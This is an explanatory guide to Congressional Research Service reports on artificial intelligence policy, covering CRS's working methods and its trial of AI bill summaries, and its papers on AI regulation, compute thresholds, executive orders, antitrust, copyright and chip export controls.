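# Congressional Research Service reports on artificial intelligence policy

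## What the Congressional Research Service is and how to find its AI reports

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the nonpartisan research arm of the United States Congress. It is part of the Library of Congress and works for the members and committees of both chambers. Its analysts and attorneys have written dozens of papers on artificial intelligence (AI), with topics ranging from autonomous weapons to election advertising. Anyone can read them for free.

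Congress created the office in 1914 as a reference service to supply lawmakers with facts and texts. First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in a newsletter about Congress, traces its analytical work to the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970, which let the director hire specialists. They could analyse a proposal, judge whether it was advisable to enact, project its results and suggest other ways to reach the same end. Today CRS does not judge whether a proposal should be enacted. Its own rules bar it from recommending a policy, and some of its former analysts think it has taken this restraint too far. Most of its papers end with a section called "Considerations for Congress", which sets out options and questions without choosing among them.

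Much of what CRS does never reaches the public. Questions from members' offices and CRS's answers are confidential. "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS," its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026. According to First Branch Forecast, CRS sent about 75,000 custom responses to congressional offices in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), and also counted 2,500 confidential memos and 1,850 in-person consultations. In the same year it published about 1,000 new reports and updated 1,700, which works out to about 28 custom responses for every report published or updated. If CRS has no public paper on a particular AI bill, it may still have analysed the bill in a confidential memo for a single office.

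CRS's output was similar the following year. It answered more than 76,000 requests in fiscal 2025, published over 1,100 new products and updated more than 1,900, according to the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026), but the number of bill summaries fell from about 6,500 to 5,407. For fiscal 2026, CRS has a budget of $136 million, 93% of it for pay, and funding for 641 full-time posts. Legis1, a political news and data service, counts about 400 policy analysts and attorneys among CRS's staff.

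### The kinds of paper

The letters at the front of a CRS number show what kind of paper it is:

- **R** marks a CRS Report, the long form. R48555, on how the United States and other governments regulate AI, is the main one on its subject.
- **IF** marks an In Focus, a brief of about two pages for a reader who needs the outline of a topic quickly.
- **IN** marks an Insight, a short note on a current event. IN12669, for example, deals with the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons.
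- **LSB** marks a Legal Sidebar, in which CRS attorneys take up one legal question. LSB11485 is about antitrust law and AI companies that work together on safety.

CRS also issues infographics (IG), videos (WVB) and podcasts (WPD). It publishes its analysts' statements to committees in a series with the prefix TE. *Examining Local Needs in Disaster Recovery* (Jaroscak, 2026) is a recent example, though it is not about AI.

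A paper keeps its number when CRS revises it, even if the title changes, so searching by number is safest. Between April and November 2026, for example, CRS cut half of the title of IF12352, on the federal office for health information technology, but kept the number. A citation that gives only the number may point to text that CRS has since rewritten, so the version date (the date of the latest revision) is the first thing to check on opening a paper.

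### How the papers became public

For more than half a century, the public had no regular way to get these reports. Congress controlled their general distribution from the early 1950s, although members could hand out copies and often did, and other reports leaked. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, posted the copies it obtained, and WikiLeaks put nearly 7,000 reports online in 2009. In 2016, open-government campaigners launched EveryCRSReport.com, a free archive.

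Congress ended the restriction in the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2018, and an official public site opened that September. The site began with the full reports, and in 2019 CRS started adding older reports and the two-page briefs. Readers can now find the papers on Congress.gov, the official site for legislation, where the Library of Congress also offers them as web pages and through an interface for bulk users. The confidential memos are still not included. Because the papers are works of the US government, anyone may copy and redistribute them whole, except for any images or text that CRS has borrowed from others.

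EveryCRSReport.com is still useful because it keeps superseded versions of reports and can show two of them side by side with the changes marked. For example, it compares the April 2025 and April 2026 versions of the Congressional Research Service's *Science and Technology Issues for the 119th Congress* (2025). Between the two, CRS softened its claim that the advance of science and technology "drives" economic growth to say that it "can drive" growth.

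### Finding a paper on AI

The quickest way to find Congressional Research Service (CRS) papers on AI is through *Artificial Intelligence: CRS Products* (R48909, 2026), a CRS paper that lists others by topic, such as health care, elections and infrastructure. It gives each paper's number, title and author but no date, so a reader has to open a paper to learn how old it is. The headings can also mislead. For example, the Legal Sidebar on copyright (LSB10922) is under "Generative AI", so someone who looks only under "AI, Patents, and Intellectual Property" will miss it.

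The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) grew from 46 entries in its first version, dated April 14, to 75 in the version of November 20. CRS added 31 entries and dropped two, a video on internet policy and an Insight on general wellness products. The infrastructure section grew the most proportionally, from three entries to ten, and nearly all the new ones are about data centres and their demand for power and water. The overview section went from six entries to thirteen, with new papers on chatbots as companions, AI and federal criminal law, and Executive Order 14409, which concerns the control of advanced AI. The defence section went from seven to twelve, and CRS added "national security" to its heading. The economics section gained a brief on AI investment and another on possible government stakes in AI firms. The "Generative AI" section has the same seven entries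 in both versions.

Not all 31 papers were new. CRS numbers its reports roughly in order, and R48694 and R48902 have lower numbers than the list itself, so the April version had probably just left them out.

The larger gap is deliberate, because CRS includes only papers that focus primarily on AI and refers readers to its internal site, which serves Congress, for the rest. This rule excludes the main reports on chip exports, even though those chips matter chiefly because they train and run AI. It also excludes the reports on self-driving cars (R45985) and on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip-making in the United States (R47523). A search for such reports on Congress.gov or EveryCRSReport.com should use the name of the subject, such as "semiconductors", rather than "artificial intelligence".

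The table below gives one starting point for each of twelve subjects. All but the last two are on the November list.

| Subject | Paper | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | R47997, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* | Uses of AI by financial firms and the policy questions they raise |
| Health care | R48319, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* | Medical and administrative uses, and the federal role |
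| Labour | IF13182, *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* | Frameworks for thinking about the effect on jobs |
| Elections and deepfakes | IF12468, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* | Constitutional questions for laws on AI in campaigns |
| Facial recognition | R48935, *Facial Recognition Technology* | Definitions, applications and policy choices |
| Algorithmic discrimination | R49490, *Algorithmic Discrimination* | The legal principles that apply |
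| Data centres | R48646, *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* | Questions and answers on electricity use |
| Biology | R47849, *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* | Uses, safety, security and oversight |
| Data privacy | R47569, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Data Privacy* | A primer on generative AI and personal data |
| Federal research funding | R48694, *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* | The research budget for fiscal 2026, AI included |
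| Self-driving cars | R45985, *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* | Road testing, safety and federal rules |
| CHIPS Act | R47523, *Frequently Asked Questions: CHIPS Act of 2022* | What the law provides and how agencies carry it out |

Searching by author also works well, since a few people write much of the catalogue. Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, is a named author of eleven of the 75 entries, including the main report on regulation and the brief on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Kelley Sayler has eight, nearly all on military technology, including both briefs on lethal autonomous weapons. Ling Zhu has seven, on data centres, cloud computing and the structure of the internet. Christopher Zirpoli covers copyright, patents and the right of publicity, which is a person's legal control over commercial uses of their name and likeness. Chris Jaikaran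 wrote the brief on removing Chinese AI models from federal agencies and led the one on Executive Order 14409. Karen Sutter is not on the list because she writes about semiconductors, export controls and trade with China.

### CRS's own trial of AI

CRS has also tried using AI in its own work. The agency writes the short bill summaries on Congress.gov and has fallen far behind. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, told senators in May 2026 that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress, too many for the 12 people who handle them (FedScoop, *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*).

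CRS has been looking for a remedy since at least March 2024, when Newlen was its interim director. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported that the service was then developing five generative models to summarize bills. Newlen was still wary, because CRS had checked examples of the AI-written summaries that the news outlet Politico sold to subscribers, and he said they "did not pass the test", according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

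Donfried reported the outcome to the House committee on June 25, 2026. CRS had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and less than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Legis1 puts the number of summaries at 3,000, which would mean that fewer than 90 passed. It would also mean that not every model summarised every bill, since that would have produced about 6,000 summaries.

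FedScoop described members as "stunned", and one concluded that policymakers should not trust the accuracy of AI. The figure does not support so broad a conclusion. Neither FedScoop's report nor the committee's published excerpts name the six models or give separate results for each. A two-year trial ending in June 2026 probably began with systems from 2024, which were several generations old by the time of the hearing, and a pooled figure can hide a wide gap between the first model and the last. CRS was also using general-purpose tools, since Newlen (2026), in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, described the Library's AI work so far as confined to existing public models. The result is a fair reason for CRS not to have published those summaries, but it does not show how well current models can summarize a bill.

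For now CRS has turned to smaller steps. Donfried told the committee that her staff had divided the work of writing a summary into separate tasks and were looking for ones that a tool could take over. An early candidate is identifying bills headed for a floor vote, so that analysts can summarise those first. CRS already uses AI for other work. One tool summarises public comments on proposed regulations and classifies them by sentiment, and staff use AI to write code for graphics.

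The larger plan depends on the $1.6 million a year that Donfried requested. According to the Library's budget justification, $1.21 million would pay five data scientists, and nearly all the rest would go to software and cloud hosting. The $1.6 million is CRS's share of a $5.4 million platform on which the Library wants to train models on legislative data. House appropriators appear to have left out CRS's share. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027*, a summary of the subcommittee's draft, gives CRS $139.7 million, which matches its current budget plus the increases it requested for pay and prices, with no additional money for AI. The full committee approved the bill in May, a month before Donfried argued for the funding. As of July 30, 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) recorded no vote on the bill by the full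 House and no markup in the Senate committee.

CRS and the Library's technology office plan a second trial in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. This time Donfried named the five products to be tested: ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Legis1 reports that the test will last 12 months, so full results are unlikely before the autumn of 2027.

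## Reports on AI regulation and frontier models

The main Congressional Research Service (CRS) paper on AI regulation is *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (R48555), from June 2025. Its author, Laurie Harris, had already written three general overviews of AI, and regulation takes up more room in each successive paper. *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (IF10608), a two-page brief from 2017, dealt mostly with research funding, jobs and coordination among agencies. Harris reported that most analysts thought general AI, meaning intelligent behaviour across a range of tasks, unlikely for decades. R46795, from May 2021, was a full-length report with a glossary of machine learning, a history of the field and a discussion of how Congress had defined AI. By then the forecast for general AI had shortened to "a decade or longer". R47644, from August 2023, added generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT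 that produce text, images or other content) and treated whether and how to regulate AI as a primary question for Congress. In R48555, Harris left out most of the technical background, sorted the ways of regulating AI into three groups, and compared American policy with that of Britain, the European Union and China.

### Defining AI in law

Congress first defined AI in a statute in 2018, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019. R46795 explains that this definition drew on a common scheme of four possible goals: systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. Not every system fits one of the four. R48555 quotes the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which describes AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people define, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or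 virtual environments".

According to CRS, AI is hard to define well in law because the term covers many different things, from facial recognition to chatbots, and all of them change quickly. A definition therefore has to be broad enough to fit later systems but narrow enough for companies to know whether a law covers them. R46795 includes the example of robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive office work. Some people call it AI because it does what human workers did, while others disagree because it does not learn. A law on "AI" that did not settle this question might cover a lot of ordinary payroll software or none of it.

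The 2020 definition also predates the boom in generative AI. It closely follows one adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. In March 2024 the OECD added "content" to its list of what an AI system produces, partly in response to generative AI. The American definition does not include that word. A lawyer could argue that a program that writes songs makes no prediction, recommendation or decision, and a court would have to decide whether predicting the next word of a lyric counts as a prediction.

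### What Congress had passed by 2025

Since the 115th Congress began in January 2017, members had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence". CRS found that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defence legislation. None of the enacted measures created broad powers to regulate AI or prohibited its use.

The count of bills is loose because it includes any bill that mentions AI. In R47644, CRS had used a stricter test for the 117th Congress (2021 and 2022), counting only bills that focused on AI or had AI-focused provisions. It found at least 75, of which six became law.

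Most of these laws apply to the government itself. The 2020 act created a national AI office and an advisory committee, and supported a network of research institutes. The Advancing American AI Act, passed as part of the fiscal 2023 defence bill, requires every agency except the Department of Defense to keep an inventory of its AI uses. By January 2025, agencies had reported more than 1,990 current and planned uses. Even these duties have proved hard to enforce. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that had not fully met AI requirements, and 31 of them were still open in May 2025.

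Regulators have mostly applied older laws to private companies' use of AI. CRS gives the example of Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that used facial recognition to watch its customers. The Federal Trade Commission accused the chain of acting unfairly and in December 2023 obtained a settlement that bars it from using the technology for five years.

### Three ways to regulate

R48555 summarizes the debate over AI regulation. Supporters of broad federal rules expect them to reduce legal uncertainty and increase public trust. Opponents argue that the industry is already regulating itself and that new rules would slow American companies while China catches up. A third group sees no need to choose between regulation and innovation and prefers targeted rules. The report's classification of possible rules by what they apply to is more useful than its summary of the debate.

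Some proposals regulate the technology itself. The AI Disclosure Act of 2023 would have required a disclaimer on anything generative AI produced, and the FTC would have enforced it. Such a rule can assign responsibility to a particular type of system, but CRS warns that it might also be rigid and miss risks "even in the short term" because the technology changes so fast.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill from the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), would have required large companies in all sectors to assess the effects of the automated systems they use for critical decisions about consumers. They would have reported to the FTC, which would have published part of the information. The bill would not have prohibited any particular use. It covered automated systems whether or not they used AI, which some analysts favour because it avoids having to define AI. Critics object to the exemption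 for smaller companies, which also sell such tools, including to state and local governments. CRS suggests that Congress could cover every company and give the small ones technical or financial help.

CRS lists bills on finance, elections and health care as examples of regulating AI by its use within one sector, but gives no arguments for or against the approach. Of its two financial examples, the Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would set up a task force on AI in financial services, and the AI PLAN Act would require a government strategy against financial crimes that use AI. Neither would place a new duty on a bank or an AI developer. Supporters of sector rules usually argue that a bank regulator understands banks, while critics usually worry that a general-purpose model serves every sector and may have no regulator of its own.

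The three groups overlap in practice. For example, CRS puts a bill on robocalls in the first group, but the bill's requirement that callers disclose that they are using AI is also a rule about one use of the technology.

### The compute threshold

The compute threshold is the easiest rule on which to test CRS's warning about rigid rules. It applies to a model once its training has used more than a set number of calculations. Executive Order (E.O.) 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it had to report to the government on how they trained and tested them. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risks".

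Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model. Because this is five times the European figure, the company must continually assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. It would have had nothing to report under that test in E.O. 14110, since it used only half the American figure.

When Biden signed the order, the American threshold was reportedly higher than the computing power that had gone into training any model then in use. By May 2025, according to an outside analysis that CRS cites, many models had passed 10^25 and one, xAI's Grok-3, had passed 10^26.

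The American threshold was set above every model of 2023, so it could only ever apply to later ones, and Grok-3 alone does not show that it had become outdated. But CRS's warning about rigidity still applies. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold can come to cover ordinary models. It can also miss capable ones, because it is based on the computing that went into a model and not on what the model can do. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of ability, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations would take 7.5 × 10^25. It would then fall below the American threshold, though not the European one, without being any less capable.

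This problem exists in current state law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, a safety law for frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models), in September 2025. It also uses 10^26 operations to define these models.

### The United States, Britain, the EU and China

CRS groups the United States with Britain because neither has a general AI statute and both rely mainly on existing regulators. Britain's 2023 policy paper set out five principles for its regulators, including safety, fairness and transparency, but did not write them into law. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 seemed more likely to legislate. CRS also notes a bill in the House of Lords to create an AI Authority.

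The EU chose one law for every sector, with duties that rise with the risk:

- It bans some uses outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must pass an assessment before sale and remain under monitoring afterwards.
- Chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and companies must label AI-generated images, audio and video.
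- Spam filters and most video games carry no duties under the act.

Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. CRS reports that some critics say the law protects fundamental rights too weakly, while others say it makes products slow and costly to launch. Meta and Apple have reportedly withheld some AI products from Europe, though CRS attributes this to the EU's data and competition rules as well as the AI Act.

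China has written separate rules for particular technologies, including deepfakes and public-facing generative AI. CRS cites an analysis that calls this approach "vertical" and the EU's "horizontal". Some observers see the Chinese rules as a burden on developers. Others think they give the public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry. CRS sees a larger difference in the Chinese government's power to steer companies through subsidies, investment funds and controlling stakes, which a comparison of statutes alone would miss. China is also a poor test of whether regulation slows innovation, because state support may offset the burden of the rules.

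### The presidential orders

Congress has passed no broad AI statute, so presidents have made most federal AI policy by executive order, which a successor can cancel at once. E.O. 14110 gave more than 50 agencies over 100 tasks. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting rules lapsed with it. He soon replaced it with E.O. 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan.

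*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (IF13268), a Congressional Research Service brief dated July 9, 2026, explains E.O. 14409 of June 2, 2026, the current order on frontier models. The order asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before they go to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Agencies are to decide which models qualify by using a classified test of their ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The test can cover a model that becomes dangerous through better algorithms, which a compute threshold could miss, but outsiders cannot check it because it is classified.

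CRS finds several gaps in the order. Companies can decline to take part, the criteria may prove too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order left agencies to define "covered frontier model" by August 1, after the date of the brief. It also provided no new funding. The Treasury is to lead a clearinghouse for information on AI-related security flaws, but had not specifically requested funds to run it in fiscal 2027. The government would also be gathering sensitive details of models and cyber threats in its own systems, which attackers could target.

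CRS sees the order as a further move from AI safety to AI security, a shift it had already noticed in R48555. It gives building human values into a system as an example of safety, and protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. The trend is real, but E.O. 14409 doesn't fit this distinction neatly. Testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer checks the danger from the model, which many researchers would call safety work. CRS also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in E.O. 14110. It quotes a national security memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order, which requires the AI that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

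The change is clearer in the role of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In R48555, CRS describes NIST as the source of the main voluntary guide to managing AI risks and the home of the AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 to develop ways of testing models. NIST later signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. CRS notes in IF13268 that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not include every frontier company. CRS lists nine tasks under E.O. 14409, and NIST appears in one of them, as a supporting agency. The National Security Agency leads the classified testing.

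IF13268 raises the question of whether Congress should keep relying on voluntary review or require tests before release. CRS contrasts the voluntary review with a case in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### Safety cooperation and antitrust law

AI companies that work together on safety face a legal risk because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. A joint promise to release models more slowly can look like an agreement to limit supply, even if the motive is safety. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Collaboration and Antitrust Law* (LSB11485), a CRS Legal Sidebar by the attorney Jay B. Sykes, examines this risk. Targeted News Service carried it on September 29, 2026. Sykes begins with a September 12 blog post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the industry should slow the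 development of frontier models. An April 2025 CRS brief, *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI*, had instead examined whether AI companies compete enough.

The question was already in dispute when Sykes wrote. An article in Lawfare in June 2026 argued that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In August, a piece in Just Security argued for a law to protect cooperation on security risks. It reported that employees of leading developers often blame the lack of cooperation on their own lawyers' worries about antitrust. It also said that the Justice Department and the FTC had made the problem worse in late 2024 by withdrawing guidance from 2000.

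A Senate bill introduced on July 23, 2026 (S. 5105) deals with sharing information about frontier-model risks, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page in a science policy bill tracker. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which are harder to defend than sharing warnings about dangerous flaws. Most of its contributors opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

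### State laws and preemption

R48555 covers state law in a short text box. In 2025, legislators in at least 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI by late April, though some were only commemorative resolutions. CRS highlights Colorado's 2024 consumer protection law and two California laws from the same year, one requiring developers to mark AI-generated content and the other requiring them to disclose their training data. It also describes SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

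CRS says little there about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It reports the complaint that a patchwork of state rules is costly for companies, especially small ones, and suggests that Congress could supply a common definition of AI. It does not give the case for letting states make their own rules. The main text also omits the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that the House had passed less than two weeks earlier.

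The moratorium was part of a budget bill that the House approved by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) pointed out that it would have set aside state rules without guaranteeing federal ones in their place. It therefore went further than the usual idea of preemption, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as replacing state laws with national standards. The Senate removed the provision on July 1. The vote was 99 to 1, according to a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes such measures.

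Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the Senate's decision a clear rejection of a federal moratorium, but by November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering another attempt, possibly through the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an order that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to take steps against state laws. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that only the Justice Department met the deadline, by forming a task force to challenge state laws in court. By June a new preemption bill had appeared in Congress.

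The administration has also pressured states directly. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reported that Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier model bill after the White House intervened. In Missouri, an AI liability bill met resistance because the state stood to lose $900 million in federal broadband money.

The patchwork argument has become weaker for frontier models. State safety laws for these models have started to resemble one another, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, although the leading companies still want a single federal standard. The argument is stronger for AI rules in general, because states continue to regulate different things.

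### What has changed since R48555

The official copy of R48555 is still the June 4, 2025 version, and several parts are out of date. It covers Newsom's veto of SB 1047 but predates SB 53, the safety law for frontier models that he signed in California the following year. New York enacted its own such law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. In July 2025, the White House published the action plan that was still pending when the report came out. The AI Safety Institute at NIST became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same week CRS published the report.

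The EU dates need the most care. CRS expected the duties for high-risk systems to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. CRS also misstated when most of the rules on chatbots and AI-generated content would apply, giving August 2025 instead of the August 2026 date in the act as passed.

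## Reports on copyright, chip exports and autonomous weapons

The CRS papers on copyright, chip exports and autonomous weapons mostly explain what existing law and policy allow, unlike R48555, which compares ways of making new rules for AI. A court ruling or a presidential decision can make such a paper out of date, so CRS revises some of them often. Its brief on US policy towards autonomous weapons had reached its fourteenth version by January 2025.

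### Copyright

The main CRS paper on copyright is *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a Legal Sidebar (LSB10922) last revised on November 17, 2026. It deals mainly with whether anyone can own the copyright in what an AI system produces, and whether AI companies infringe copyright when they train their models on protected works.

Courts have ruled that a work made without human help cannot be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture that he said an AI program had created "autonomously". The US Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued in June 2022. The case was pending when the Congressional Research Service (2023) published an early version of the Sidebar. Thaler lost in the district court in August 2023 and on appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human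 author, partly because the act refers to authors' lifespans, family members and signatures. The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires one. Congress could therefore amend the act to protect machine-made works, but opponents could challenge the change as unconstitutional.

Under guidance that the Copyright Office issued in March 2023, copyright protection for a work made with AI depends on how much creative control the person had over its expression. A prompt alone does not give enough control. Applicants can claim only their own contributions and must identify and disclaim any AI-generated parts. For the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, the office protected the text and the arrangement of the images but not the AI-generated images themselves. It rejected *SURYAST*, a picture that an AI system made from the applicant's photograph and a van Gogh painting, because the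 system had determined how the two were combined. By January 2025 the office had registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material.

Some applicants compare AI programs to cameras. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer can own the copyright in a photograph through choices such as composition and lighting. The Copyright Office instead compares an AI user to a client who hires an artist and gives only "general directions". CRS treats the issue as unsettled because courts do not have to follow the office, and a lawsuit is pending over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, another picture the office refused to register. The office also based its view of prompts on "current generally available technology", so its reasoning may not hold for tools that give users finer control.

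The training question turns on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the market for the work.

Copyright owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, according to a survey that CRS cites. In June 2025, two federal judges in northern California ruled on the use of books to train AI, one in a case against Anthropic (*Bartz*) and the other in a case against Meta (*Kadrey*). Both found that the training itself was fair use. They agreed that it was highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books, and that the amount copied did not count against the companies.

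The two judges disagreed about market harm. The *Bartz* judge found that Anthropic's model, Claude, did not produce infringing copies that would displace demand for the books. The *Kadrey* judge thought that competition from non-infringing AI books on the same subjects, known as market dilution, could also count as harm. Meta won largely because the plaintiffs had not developed evidence of market dilution. The judge suggested that such evidence might decide other cases against AI companies, which makes *Kadrey* a weaker precedent for them than its result suggests.

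The judges also differed on pirated books. The *Bartz* judge ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download pirated copies and keep them in a permanent library, only parts of which it used for training. The *Kadrey* judge considered Meta's downloads a step in training and therefore fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

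The Sidebar covers only one appeals court ruling on training, which went against the developer. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence had no right to copy case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train its own research tool. CRS thinks the decision may matter little for generative AI because the ROSS tool quoted existing legal opinions and produced no new text. The same month the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence. The Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that some training would be fair use and some would not.

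An AI system's output can infringe copyright even if its training is lawful. The copyright owner has to prove that the system copied the work and that the output is "substantially similar" to it. Disney and Universal are suing the image company Midjourney over pictures of characters from films such as *Frozen*. A song in a performer's general style might not infringe any copyright, because the law protects particular works and not styles.

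CRS says Congress could legislate on AI training and copyright or wait for more court rulings. Some bills would make companies liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had used their works, and the CLEAR Act would require developers to disclose the works they train on to the Copyright Office. The White House wants to leave fair use to the courts. If the courts decide that training is not fair use, Congress would also have to consider how companies could license millions of works. Possibilities include collecting societies, like those that manage music rights, and compulsory licences. The Copyright Office has reservations about compulsory licences and recommends letting the voluntary market develop for now.

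Three other Legal Sidebars cover related areas of law. LSB11251 is about patents and whether an invention made with AI has a human inventor. LSB11097 discusses whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also shields AI companies from liability for text their systems generate. LSB11052 discusses a federal right of publicity, which would give people nationwide protection against AI imitations of their voice or likeness.

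### Controls on chip exports

*U.S. Export Controls and China* (R48642, 2025) explains how the controls on advanced chips developed up to September 2025. Before 2018, American companies could sell China many of the products and services it needed to build a chip industry. The first Trump administration mainly restricted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei, by adding them to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on the list. In 2020 the administration extended the controls to foreign factories that used American technology to make chips for Huawei.

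The Biden administration added controls on the technology itself. From October 2022, sellers needed a licence to export to China certain advanced chips and equipment for making them. In December 2024, the government extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory used with AI chips.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing chips that fell outside it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the rule covered chips that both exceeded 600 trillion operations per second and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. In November 2022 the company began marketing the A800, a version for China with the link speed cut to 400 GB/s, which exempted it from the rule regardless of its computing speed. Slower links are a handicap because developers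 train large models on thousands of connected chips, but the modified chips were still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek, the subject of a separate CRS brief (IF13051), used another of them, the H800, for its language model.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the test to consider a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. Nvidia then announced the H20, which had fewer processing cores but memory suited to running AI models. The government began requiring a licence to export the H20 in 2025, then approved sales that August in return for 15% of the proceeds.

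CRS also finds gaps in controls on named companies. The Entity List covers only the parts of a company that it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly moved some research teams and technology there. Honor was never on the list, so it could resume working with American suppliers. New rules also take time to develop, which gives Chinese buyers a chance to stockpile chips and equipment.

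Some people want to loosen the controls on chip exports to China so that American firms earn more and Chinese firms depend on them. They also argue that the controls encourage China to make its own chips, though CRS notes that China already has a policy of self-reliance. Others say sales would give China the advanced chips it cannot yet make. Congress could write the existing rules into law, which would make it harder for a president to relax them as part of a trade deal.

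Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting computing power instead of buying chips. CRS noted in its 2023 brief that there were no controls on Chinese AI firms' use of cloud services, inside or outside China. The Biden administration tried to restrict this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires exporters to get licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The September 2025 version of R48642 predates this rule.

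### The 25% charge on chips for China

R48642 also predates President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the U.S. government received 25%. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (LSB11409), a Legal Sidebar of March 23, 2026, addresses whether this arrangement is legal.

The government collects the money through an import tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, but a Commerce Department rule of January 2026 requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. The importer pays a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country for the test. The department considers export licences case by case, whereas it previously presumed that it would refuse them.

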